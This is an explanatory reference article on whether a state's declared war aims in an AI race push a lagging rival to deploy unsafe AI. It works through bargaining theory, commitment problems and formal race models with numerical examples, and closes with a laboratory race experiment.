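# How declared war aims in an AI race affect a rival's willingness to cut safety corners

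## War aims, commitment problems and the claim to be tested

A *war aim* is what a state intends to obtain from a war or a long strategic competition. In a race to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), it is what a state intends to do to its rival if it wins. Governments sometimes announce such aims, and the rival then learns what defeat would mean for it. The question is whether this makes the rival more willing to deploy AI systems that it has not made safe. The theory of bargaining and war in international relations and the study of competition between AI developers both bear on this question.

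Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a widespread American belief that a race is already under way, but they think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They warn that such a race would push both countries towards weaker safety practices. The *laggard* is the side that is behind in a technology race. *Cutting corners* means deploying a system before its makers understand or reduce its risks, to gain speed or capability. A laggard has an obvious motive to cut corners, since testing takes time.

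Losing a technology race is usually survivable. The AI race looks different to some governments because they think the winner could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder get its way against all rivals and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, the AI governance researchers Patell and Guest (2026) stress that it is not at all clear that AI could confer such an advantage, but add that rivals may still act on the fear of it.

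### Real and declared aims, limited and maximalist aims

A *declared aim* is one that a state announces in public or conveys to its rival, and it may differ from the state's real aim. On 9 September 1914, the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg commissioned an internal document now known as the September Programme. According to 1914-1918-Online's *War Aims and War Aims Discussions*, it set out a wish to annex land and push Russia's borders as far east as possible. *War Aims and Strategic Policy in the Great War 1914-1918* records that governments on all sides often examined their aims during the war, but that whether they published the results depended on politics at home and within their alliances. The AI counterpart would be a government that vows to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other states' sovereignty, but intends to break the vow once it is strong enough. Patell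 and Guest describe this kind of deception as an obstacle to any American promise of restraint.

A *limited aim* leaves the rival's government and independence in place. According to Millman (2017), in *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Great Britain and Ireland)*, Britain went to war in 1914 with limited aims: to restore Belgian sovereignty, and to preserve the balance of power by defending France and chastening Germany. In an AI race, the vow about sovereignty would be a limited aim if it were honest. A *maximalist aim* would end the rival's government, independence or standing as a power, as with the Allied demand for unconditional surrender from January 1943. For AI, Patell and Guest use the term *trampling* to mean using a decisive strategic advantage to undermine another country's survival.

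Outsiders can find it hard to tell which kind they face. Millman holds that Britain's permanent aims never changed during the war, but that its secondary aims multiplied until people mistook many of them for non-negotiable demands. *War Aims and War Aims Discussions (Germany)* (2017), in the same encyclopedia, traces a century of argument among historians over whether Germany's leadership had planned a conquest from the start or had acted mainly on defensive grounds. A rival in the middle of a contest has much less evidence than those historians.

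### Why states fight when war wastes resources

Bargaining theory gives some reason to doubt that a state will fight, or gamble, when its enemy means to destroy it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all, given that war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Two governments could in principle agree beforehand on the settlement that a war would produce, and avoid the war. Even if each expects to gain by fighting, that does not explain why they fight, because both could gain more by settling.

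Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A would therefore rather settle than fight if it gets more than 0.5, and B would rather settle if it gets more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. Both sides prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war, and these splits form the *bargaining range*. More generally, if A wins with probability *p* and the two sides' costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width equals the total cost of the war.

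The result depends on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Third, the two sides can divide the prize finely, or compensate for an uneven split with money or concessions elsewhere.

War aims affect the costs in Fearon's model, which measures the cost of war relative to the value of what is at stake. The same casualties therefore count for less when the stakes are higher. If A's aims double what B stands to lose, while the fighting itself costs B no more than before, B's cost falls from 0.1 to 0.05 of the stake and the top of the range drops from 0.7 to 0.65. That leaves less room for a deal, but one is still possible. In this model, a maximalist aim cannot produce a war between rational states unless something also stops them from settling.

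Private information is one possible explanation for war. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate. In Fearon's example, the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it said its forces were better than they supposed, and explaining how it planned to win might have spoiled the plan. Leventoğlu and Tarar later showed, in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* (2008), that private information need not lead to war if the two sides can keep exchanging offers and are patient enough.

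Another possible explanation for war is a prize that nobody can divide, and a government's own survival looks like one. Fearon thought this explanation logically sound but rarely convincing. The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). He argued that two sides fighting over an indivisible prize would both do better to draw lots for it, with the same odds as in a war but without the destruction. They do not, because the loser would refuse to hand over the prize. A government that lost such a draw would hardly accept its own overthrow. For Powell, then, the obstacle is that the sides cannot bind themselves to a deal, which is also the obstacle that matters most when power is shifting.

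### The promise that a rising state cannot make

A *commitment problem* occurs when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break it. Powell's version has four conditions: the parties are dividing a stream of benefits over time and cannot bind themselves to future divisions; either can use force to lock in an expected share; using force destroys some of the benefits; and the balance of power between them is changing.

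Let the prize now yield 1 a year for five years, and let war reduce each side's payoff by 0.05 for every year that remains. B would win a war today with probability 0.5, but A is growing stronger, so B's probability will fall to 0.1 by next year. For simplicity, both sides value future years as much as the present one.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 a year for five years, or 2.25. If B waits, the most A can offer it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year on, A will be much stronger and could win 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 a year by force, or 3.4 over the remaining four years. A will therefore accept no less than 3.4 of the 4 still to be divided, which leaves B at most 0.6. Peace is worth at most 1.6 to B, less than the 2.25 it expects from fighting, so B fights.

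| | This year | Next four years | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.45 | 1.80 | 2.25 |
| Peace, on the best terms A would honour | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Peace, on terms that would match war | 1.00 | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The bottom row shows the deal that fails. B would stay at peace if A promised it slightly more than 1.25 over the last four years, or about 0.31 a year. A would make that promise today, because it would keep nearly 2.75 for itself, compared with the 2.25 it can expect from war. In effect, A is offering a limited aim: it will grow strong but still leave B a tolerable share. B cannot believe this promise, even though A is sincere today, because next year A could get 3.4 by breaking it.

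Whether bargaining fails depends on the size and speed of the shift. Powell's general condition is that it fails when the amount one side can take by force rises by more than the two sides would together save by not fighting. Here A's expected payoff from war rises from 2.25 to 3.4, a gain of 1.15, while peace saves only 0.5. If B's chance of winning had fallen only to 0.3, a stronger A would have had reason to leave B up to 1.4 over the last four years. Peace would then have been worth up to 2.4 to B, and B could have accepted it. B could accept peace only if its chance of winning stayed above about 0.26.

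Fearon had already argued that a declining state may attack without expecting an invasion, because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. Germany in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but Fearon judges that such a deal would have been so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that fear of Russian growth made Germany much more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

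The mechanism has limits as an explanation for war. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007), Fearon noted that a war driven purely by a commitment problem should end only when one side defeats the other, or when an outside change, such as third-party intervention, makes a deal enforceable. Yet most wars between states end in negotiated settlements. Fearon still found the explanation compelling for some wars, including wars of regime change, where one or both sides are convinced the other cannot be trusted.

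### What a declaration can add

On a strict reading of the example, declared aims have no effect. Fearon and Powell assume that the two states understand each other's motives perfectly. B knows that a stronger A will take what it can, so B is not reassured by a promise of restraint and learns nothing new from a threat of conquest. The same theory that makes the fear of losing look rational therefore raises a serious objection to the idea that statements matter.

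Statements can matter only if B is unsure whether A will keep its word. Suppose B thinks A might be a state that keeps its word even when it need not, which would give B half the prize in each of the last four years, worth 2 in all. If B puts the chance of this at 60 per cent, peace is worth 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.44, and B stays at peace. If a speech by A's leader lowers B's estimate to 30 per cent, peace is worth 2.02, and B fights. B's choice changes at about 46 per cent. A declaration has the most effect on a rival near that point and none on a rival that had already assumed the worst.

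Real governments are unsure about more than a rival's motives. Patell and Guest write that an adversary of the United States might doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. The more the adversary doubts these things, the less reassurance it needs.

An *assurance* is a promise not to harm a rival that complies or holds back. Many assurances are *cheap talk*, statements a state can make and break without penalty. Fearon added a round of cheap talk to a simple bargaining model, letting one side announce how willing it was to fight, and found that the announcement changed neither the other side's demand nor the risk of war. Strong and weak speakers alike would say whatever brought the mildest demand, so the other side could learn nothing from the announcement. A *costly signal* is an act or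 promise with consequences that a state with other intentions would be unwilling to accept. The standard example is mobilising troops in a crisis.

Patell and Guest explain why even costly signals may fail here. An aggressive state might accept almost any loss now for the later benefits of a decisive strategic advantage. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and because power may alter the people who hold it. A sincere assurance from one government does not bind its successor. Both problems concern promises of restraint. Threats may work differently, since a state that plans to crush its rival usually has reason to hide it. How far rivals believe either kind of statement in practice is an empirical question.

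The size of the feared shift is also disputed. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon, writing alongside Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argued that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. According to a commentary from LawAI, an institute that works on law and AI, the winner of the race will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence survives. In terms of the example, B's chances would then stay above the break-even point and a bargain would remain possible. But a government acts on its own estimate of the shift, which may be wrong.

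### What a rival can do about a feared shift

The theory explains why a state might accept serious losses or risks now rather than trust a stronger rival later, but not which ones it would accept. Fearon and Powell wrote about war, while a laggard in an AI race also has other options.

The rival can accept the leader's terms and give up the contest, but concessions may lead to further demands. In 1939 the Finnish government refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Fearon believes both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

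The rival can bargain over the shift in power itself, which is more promising than bargaining over how the leader will behave afterwards. Fearon notes that a rising state may have reason to limit or give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, and he interprets the old European custom of territorial "compensation" this way. The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes a proposal for an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses.

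A rival that is behind can hide and harden its assets so that the leader's advantage does less damage when it comes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States adopt a policy of resilience, modelled on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

A laggard could try to stop the leader by sabotage or open attack. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to end a rival's AI programme. The laggard could bomb data centres, but China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. They do not rule it out, however. The United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a government that could see its rival's AI improving explosively might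 do the same.

Finally, the laggard can race with fewer precautions by shortening tests, deploying sooner and handing more control to systems it does not yet understand. This last response is the subject of this report. It requires no agreement with the leader and no act of war, and a government can do it without admitting it, perhaps even to itself. Patell and Guest write in a footnote that foreign governments might turn to increasingly reckless development and deployment to keep pace with the United States, but then return to preventive war.

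### The claim in four links

The claim that declared war aims lead a rival to cut safety corners is a chain, and it can break at any link.

1. The declaration changes what the rival believes about its fate if it loses. This fails if the rival had already assumed the worst, or if it takes the statement for bluster.
2. That belief raises the rival's expected loss from defeat. The expected loss depends on how bad the winner's intentions are and also on how likely the winner is to be able to carry them out. A government that trusts its nuclear deterrent, or that regards superintelligence as science fiction, may hear a maximalist aim, believe it, and feel little more endangered.
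3. A larger expected loss makes the rival accept more risk. Models of AI races represent the dread of a rival's victory by a quantity called enmity, and in one model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it.
4. The extra risk takes the form of unsafe deployment. The rival might put its effort into espionage, sabotage or hardened bunkers instead, or might conclude that an unreliable system would not help it catch up.

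If each link held independently in 70% of cases, the whole chain would hold in about 25%. The overall effect could therefore be small even if each step had a modest effect.

History can test the links only imperfectly. The political scientist Erik Gartzke replied to Fearon in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that the conditions Fearon named are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular war broke out is much like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A single case in which a threatened state did or did not take reckless risks is therefore weak evidence. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Reiter argues in *How Wars End* (2010) that a state may hold out for absolute victory because it fears that its enemy would break any lesser settlement. Fearon similarly explains the Allied demand of 1943 by saying that the Allies doubted a deal with Hitler would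 hold. Existing deep distrust can produce both the maximalist aim on one side and the risk-taking on the other, and the two will then appear together even if the declaration changed nothing.

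## How fear of losing changes the risk a rival will accept

The third link in the chain is that a larger expected loss makes a player more willing to take risks. Most of the relevant race models include enmity, which is how much a player dreads the rival's victory. At an enmity of 0, the player does not mind who wins, and at 1, the player considers the rival's victory as bad as a disaster that ruins both sides. A declared aim has an effect in such a model if it changes a player's enmity or beliefs about how the race works.

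### The largest risk worth taking

The following illustration is this reference's own and comes from no published model. A laggard counts victory as 0, defeat as −*e* and disaster as −1, where *e* is its enmity. If it develops AI safely, it wins with probability *p*, so it can expect −(1 − *p*)*e*. If it cuts corners, it causes a disaster with probability *d*. When no disaster happens, it wins with a higher probability *p*′, so it can expect −*d* − (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*′)*e*. Cutting corners is the better choice when

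*d* < (*p*′ − *p*)*e* / (1 − (1 − *p*′)*e*)

The right-hand side is the largest risk of disaster that the laggard will tolerate. Its numerator is the benefit of a better chance of avoiding defeat. Its denominator is the difference between a disaster and what the laggard can otherwise expect after cutting corners. As enmity rises, the benefit grows and the difference shrinks, so the tolerable risk rises faster than enmity does. If cutting corners raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 50%, the results are:

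| Enmity | Largest tolerable risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.6 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 49% |
| 1.0 | 60% |

A laggard seldom knows what the winner will do, so its enmity is an average over the possibilities. Suppose its enmity would be 0.9 toward a winner with maximalist aims and 0.2 toward one with limited aims. If the laggard thinks the leader has a 30% chance of being maximalist, its enmity is 0.41 and it will tolerate a risk of about 15%. If a speech raises that estimate to 60%, its enmity becomes 0.62 and it will tolerate about 27%. It would then deploy a system with a 20% risk of disaster, which it would have rejected before the speech. With or without the speech, it would deploy a system with a 5% risk and reject one with a 40% risk.

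The risk a laggard will tolerate also depends on how much cutting corners improves its chance of winning and on how careless it thinks the leader is. If cutting corners raised that chance from 20% to 25%, the laggard would tolerate a risk of only 14% even at an enmity of 0.9. At an enmity of 0.3, a laggard facing a careful leader tolerates 11%. If it thinks the leader would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster after winning, its average harm from losing is 0.44 and it tolerates 17%. A government would also have to estimate *d*, which nobody knows how to measure, and the error in its estimate could easily exceed the effect of the speech.

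### Enmity in the Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

The leader does nothing in the illustration, but race models let each side respond to the other. Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also its chance of success, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

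In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams share. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of all cases if there are *n* teams. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/*en*. If µ/*en* is above 1, the teams take every precaution.

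With two teams and µ equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 0 at any enmity up to 0.5, 33% at 0.75 and 50% at 1. An alarming statement that raised enmity from 0.1 to 0.4 would therefore not change the risk.

The results change when the teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners because they have little chance otherwise, so the winner may be unsafe when both teams are weak. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the stronger team always wins, but it may have to give up some safety to stop the weaker one from overtaking it. If the gap in capability is Δ and the leader's safety is *s*, the laggard must drop its own safety to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The laggard therefore stops competing once the leader's safety has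 fallen to Δ/*e*. With a gap of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe as long as enmity is no higher than 0.3. At an enmity of 0.5 it runs a 40% risk of disaster, and at 0.9 a 67% risk.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with µ equal to 1:

| Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
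| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 adds 50 percentage points of risk when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but only 11 when each team knows its own. A race between teams that know their own capability is already so dangerous at moderate enmity that more enmity can add little. Other features of the race can matter as much as enmity. When no capabilities are known, having five teams instead of two raises the risk at an enmity of 0.5 from zero to 60%. With two such teams and µ equal to 2, which makes skill matter more relative to corner-cutting, the risk is zero even at an enmity of 1.

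### Why a capable laggard gambles and a hopeless one gives up

The teams in that model make a single choice, whereas a real laggard can wait, learn and deploy later. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race between two states that unfolds over time. Each state's knowledge of the technology is at level 1, 2 or 3. In every period, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level, and it decides whether to deploy the technology and which version to use. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker one that it understands better. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

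In the model, deploying at the limit of one's knowledge carries a risk of disaster, δ<sub>0</sub>, and deploying one step below the limit carries a smaller risk, δ<sub>1</sub>. An attempt can also fail without causing a disaster, and the race then continues. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if either causes a disaster.

Proposition 2 in the draft compares a race in which the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1 with a race in which the laggard has caught up at level 2. The result depends on enmity and on what Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance, the chance that an attempt with the weaker technology ends the race, whether in victory or disaster. What matters is the product of the two:

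| Enmity × low-tech performance | What the states do | More dangerous race |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2δ<sub>1</sub> | Both wait until one has mastered the technology | Neither; no risk |
| Between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and a higher threshold, τ | The laggard waits; tied states deploy the weaker, safer version | The tie |
| Above τ | The laggard deploys at the limit of its knowledge | The race with a gap |

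The lower threshold is the level of enmity, *e*, above which a state does better by trying the safer version now than by waiting. If two tied states both wait, they have equal chances of mastering the technology first, so each can expect −*e*/2. If one tries the safer version now, the race may end at once. That state avoids the expected loss of *e*/2 whenever the race ends, but loses 1 whenever it ends in disaster. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if *e*/2 times low-tech performance is greater than δ<sub>1</sub>. If low-tech performance is 14% and the safer version carries a 1% risk of disaster, the states take no risks until enmity passes about 0.14.

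A laggard needs a stronger reason to gamble, since it can match the safer version's performance only by going to the limit of its own knowledge, where the risk is δ<sub>0</sub>. It will take that risk if it dreads defeat and has a fair chance of winning this way. If it catches up, it can get the same performance at less risk, which is why a close race can be safer than one with a frustrated laggard. A laggard whose technology hardly ever works stays out, even if it hates the leader, because it gains nothing from deploying it. The threshold formula gives similar results. If cutting corners raises a laggard's chance of winning from 1% to 3%, it will tolerate a risk of 14% at an enmity of 0.9, compared with 49% for the more capable laggard above.

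The effect of a maximalist declaration therefore depends on how far behind the rival is. A state that is hopelessly behind may do nothing, while one that is a step behind may start to gamble, so the size of China's lag matters a great deal. If the leader expects the laggard to deploy something dangerous, it has a reason to deploy early itself and end the race before that happens.

Changing most of the model's parameters can raise or lower the risk. Even making the technology safer can raise it, because states may then deploy a version they had been avoiding. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the laggard can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. When enmity is 0.6, the risk has to be higher before either holds back.

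In the model, enmity itself never lowers the risk. It affects only how bad it is to lose, and cutting corners is a way to avoid losing, so more enmity can only make cutting corners more attractive. It may still have no effect, as when a laggard has no hope of winning or both states are already taking the largest risks open to them. Proposition 2 also holds only if δ<sub>1</sub> is low, δ<sub>0</sub> is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly enough. Where several outcomes are stable, Stafford and colleagues study the one with the least risk, so a real race could turn out worse.

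### When a small lead decides the race

A declaration may also change what the rival believes about the race itself. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the Armstrong model by letting luck affect who wins. In their model, a race is *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5, and an 88% chance when it is 20.

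More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck matters much, giving up some safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so states keep their precautions. When the smallest advantage settles the matter, each state has a strong reason to give up a little more safety than the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states do not know each other's capabilities, risk always rises with decisiveness, unless the risk is zero. When states do know each other's capabilities, the proof covers only the two extremes, and simulations show the risk rising steeply and then falling slightly once decisiveness is above about 20. High decisiveness also makes a given amount of enmity more harmful, so a race can become extremely dangerous even when enmity is fairly low.

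In this model, a larger prize raises enmity. Decisiveness is a separate matter of how small a lead is enough to win, so a declared bid for dominance does not necessarily make a race look more decisive. When Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world", he was making a claim about the prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity can be high: the states may already be bitter rivals, or the technology may give the winner a great deal of extra power. Even bitter rivals would not take large risks over a slightly better fighter jet. A declared aim of lasting dominance can raise enmity for both reasons at once, because the rival learns from it that the speaker is hostile and expects the technology to be powerful.

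To signal decisiveness, a statement would have to claim something more, for instance that whoever is first by a few months will stay ahead for good. Governments that want dominance often have such a race in mind, and a rival may infer that they do. In proposing an extension of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that even a state that thinks the race is open might cut corners if it believes its opponent thinks a small lead will settle it.

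Historical examples from Emery-Xu and colleagues give their theory some support. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to race, while North Korea, also far behind the leading powers, began a programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to enmity. They also describe how Soviet boasts about missiles backfired. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give way. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This shows that a rival can react strongly to what it believes about the other side, but Khrushchev was boasting about capability and said nothing new about Soviet aims. The examples are also weak tests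 of the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

### Rulers for whom defeat is worse than disaster

The most important simplifying assumption about enmity in all three models is that it never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to the other's victory, but set that case aside. Stafford and colleagues also limit themselves to states for which a shared disaster is worse than defeat. Their example is two leaders who would each rather see the other country dominate the world than see both countries destroyed in a nuclear war.

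This is reasonable for a country as a whole but less so for the people who govern it. A ruler who loses a war may lose office, freedom or life, even if most citizens go on living much as before. In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke analysed the resulting incentive, which they called *gambling for resurrection*. A leader who expects to fall from power if a war ends badly has little to lose by continuing it, or by trying something reckless that might still bring victory, even though the country will suffer more if the gamble fails.

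Hein Goemans argued in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders of partly repressive regimes are especially likely to gamble, because they cannot hold down the opposition after even a modest defeat and expect exile, prison or death. Democratic leaders usually risk only their office, and the most repressive dictators can often survive a limited defeat. Germany's leaders in the First World War were one of his main examples of rulers who fought on for a large victory because a moderate loss would have ruined them.

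In the threshold formula, a laggard whose enmity is above 1 may accept almost any risk. Playing safe becomes as bad as a certain disaster once enmity reaches 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the laggard's chance of winning safely. That point is 1.25 if the chance is 20%, and only just above 1 if the laggard has almost no chance. In theory, a ruler with almost no chance and enmity at that point would deploy a system that was sure to fail if the only alternative were losing, although a ruler with the same poor chances and an enmity of 0.95 would still want reasonable odds.

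A declared aim of regime change threatens the ruler personally. But enmity compares defeat with disaster, and an AI disaster severe enough to destroy a country would probably kill its ruler as well. In that case, the prospect of execution brings the ruler's enmity close to 1 but not above it. Enmity exceeds 1 if the ruler expects to survive the disaster, perhaps in a bunker, or would rather die along with the enemy than be defeated by it. The first possibility is more realistic, because most AI disasters short of extinction would leave some people alive, and rulers have better shelters than their subjects.

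In one extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues suppose that autocracies care less than democracies about avoiding a disaster. Under this assumption, risk is higher when more of the competitors are autocracies. A democracy also takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy, because it expects the autocracy to cut corners. The assumption comes from research on military casualties and may not carry over to AI, since a ruler who depends on personal control has a special reason to fear a system that nobody controls.

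The models also give both sides the same enmity, although a hostile declaration mainly affects the side that hears it. This matters less than one might expect when capabilities are public, because the leader's safety in the Armstrong model depends on Δ/*e*, where *e* is the laggard's enmity alone. A leader that frightens the laggard must then cut its own safety to stay ahead, even if it feels no more hostile than before. Its threats may therefore weaken its own precautions before the laggard has deployed anything.

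### When fear of disaster favours a pause

A state is more willing to take risks when losing would be worse for it, and less willing when a disaster would be worse, but the same technology may make both worse. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race to build superintelligence undermine the case for racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then a race to build it would also make war between great powers and loss of control more likely. The paper describes the situation as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

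In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, showed how the same race can take either form. Their model gives the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) a payoff of *A* and the second a payoff of *B*. A country that proceeds carefully while the other races has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either country races, both suffer harm *c*. Racing is the best choice whatever the other does when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. When it is less than *c*, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable.

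Declared aims affect the model through *B*, the value of coming second. If *A* is 10, *x* is 0.3, *c* is 1.5 and *B* is 4, the left-hand side is 1.2 and the two countries can sustain mutual caution. If they come to believe that the winner will keep most of the benefits and *B* falls to 1, the left-hand side rises to 1.8 and they can no longer sustain it. The loser always gets some benefit in the model, so it does not cover a winner that overthrows the losing government. That would make *B* negative and raise the left-hand side further.

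*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) gives the fullest argument that self-interest could favour a pause. In its model, states either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause to make development safe. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat by a safe winner is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*, where *C* can be much greater than 1. *W* is the winner's advantage, which includes hostility between the rivals and the speed at which victory turns into military power. On the scale used earlier, enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*), so it rises if the winner would be harsher and falls if the catastrophe would be worse.

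Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations, which they call worlds. In Preemption both states race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust, both would rather pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. Their formulas give the following results for two equally capable states that are fairly sure a lead would bring victory:

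| | Winner's advantage of 1 | Winner's advantage of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | *C* below 1.6 | *C* below 0.8 |
| Trust | *C* from 1.6 to 8.9 | *C* from 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | *C* above 8.9 | *C* above 5.9 |

A less threatening winner thus roughly halves the harm from catastrophe (*C*) at which a mutual pause becomes possible. It also makes a lagging state more willing to pause. When one state has a substantial lead (0.3 on the model's scale), the leader is willing to pause at any value of *C*. The laggard joins in only if *C* is above about 3.9 when the winner's advantage is 1, or about 2.5 when it is 0.7.

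These results favour limited aims but also show that fear of the technology can outweigh fear of the rival. If two governments thought losing control would be ten times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both would pause even if the winner took everything. Roussel and colleagues believe governments are moving in this direction. Their evidence includes American opinion polls, expert statements, an executive order by the Biden administration, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed. Most of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and none of it measures how a government weighs an AI catastrophe against defeat.

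Another problem is that a state that pauses in the model can still win the race, with no risk of catastrophe. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to careful development than to stopping, and it assumes that enough care can make superintelligence completely safe. A real ban would deny both states the benefits of victory while it lasted, so they might find it harder to accept. The model also treats *C* as known and the same for both sides. If one government thinks the danger is exaggerated, it may race while the other pauses.

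Two other 2026 models point to different outcomes. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that the United States and China would sabotage each other in a simple one-round game, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Growing existential risks could make cooperation possible. If the one-round result is right, a frightened rival would put some of its extra effort into sabotage instead of unsafe deployment. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studied firms, which don't risk losing a government. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A large enough prize can therefore produce a reckless race even when the losers face no threat.

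### People in a laboratory race

Few researchers have tested how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports results from 338 online participants. They played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize.

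Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback that would wipe out a winner's earnings. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han varied only that maximum between groups. They did not assign anyone to be ahead or behind, or vary what a winner would do to the loser.

The results supported neither preregistered hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and players who took more risks in a separate task did not choose it significantly more often. The rules of the game may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum is 90%. Playing Unsafe once earns about 99 points on average, compared with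 59 for playing Safe throughout.

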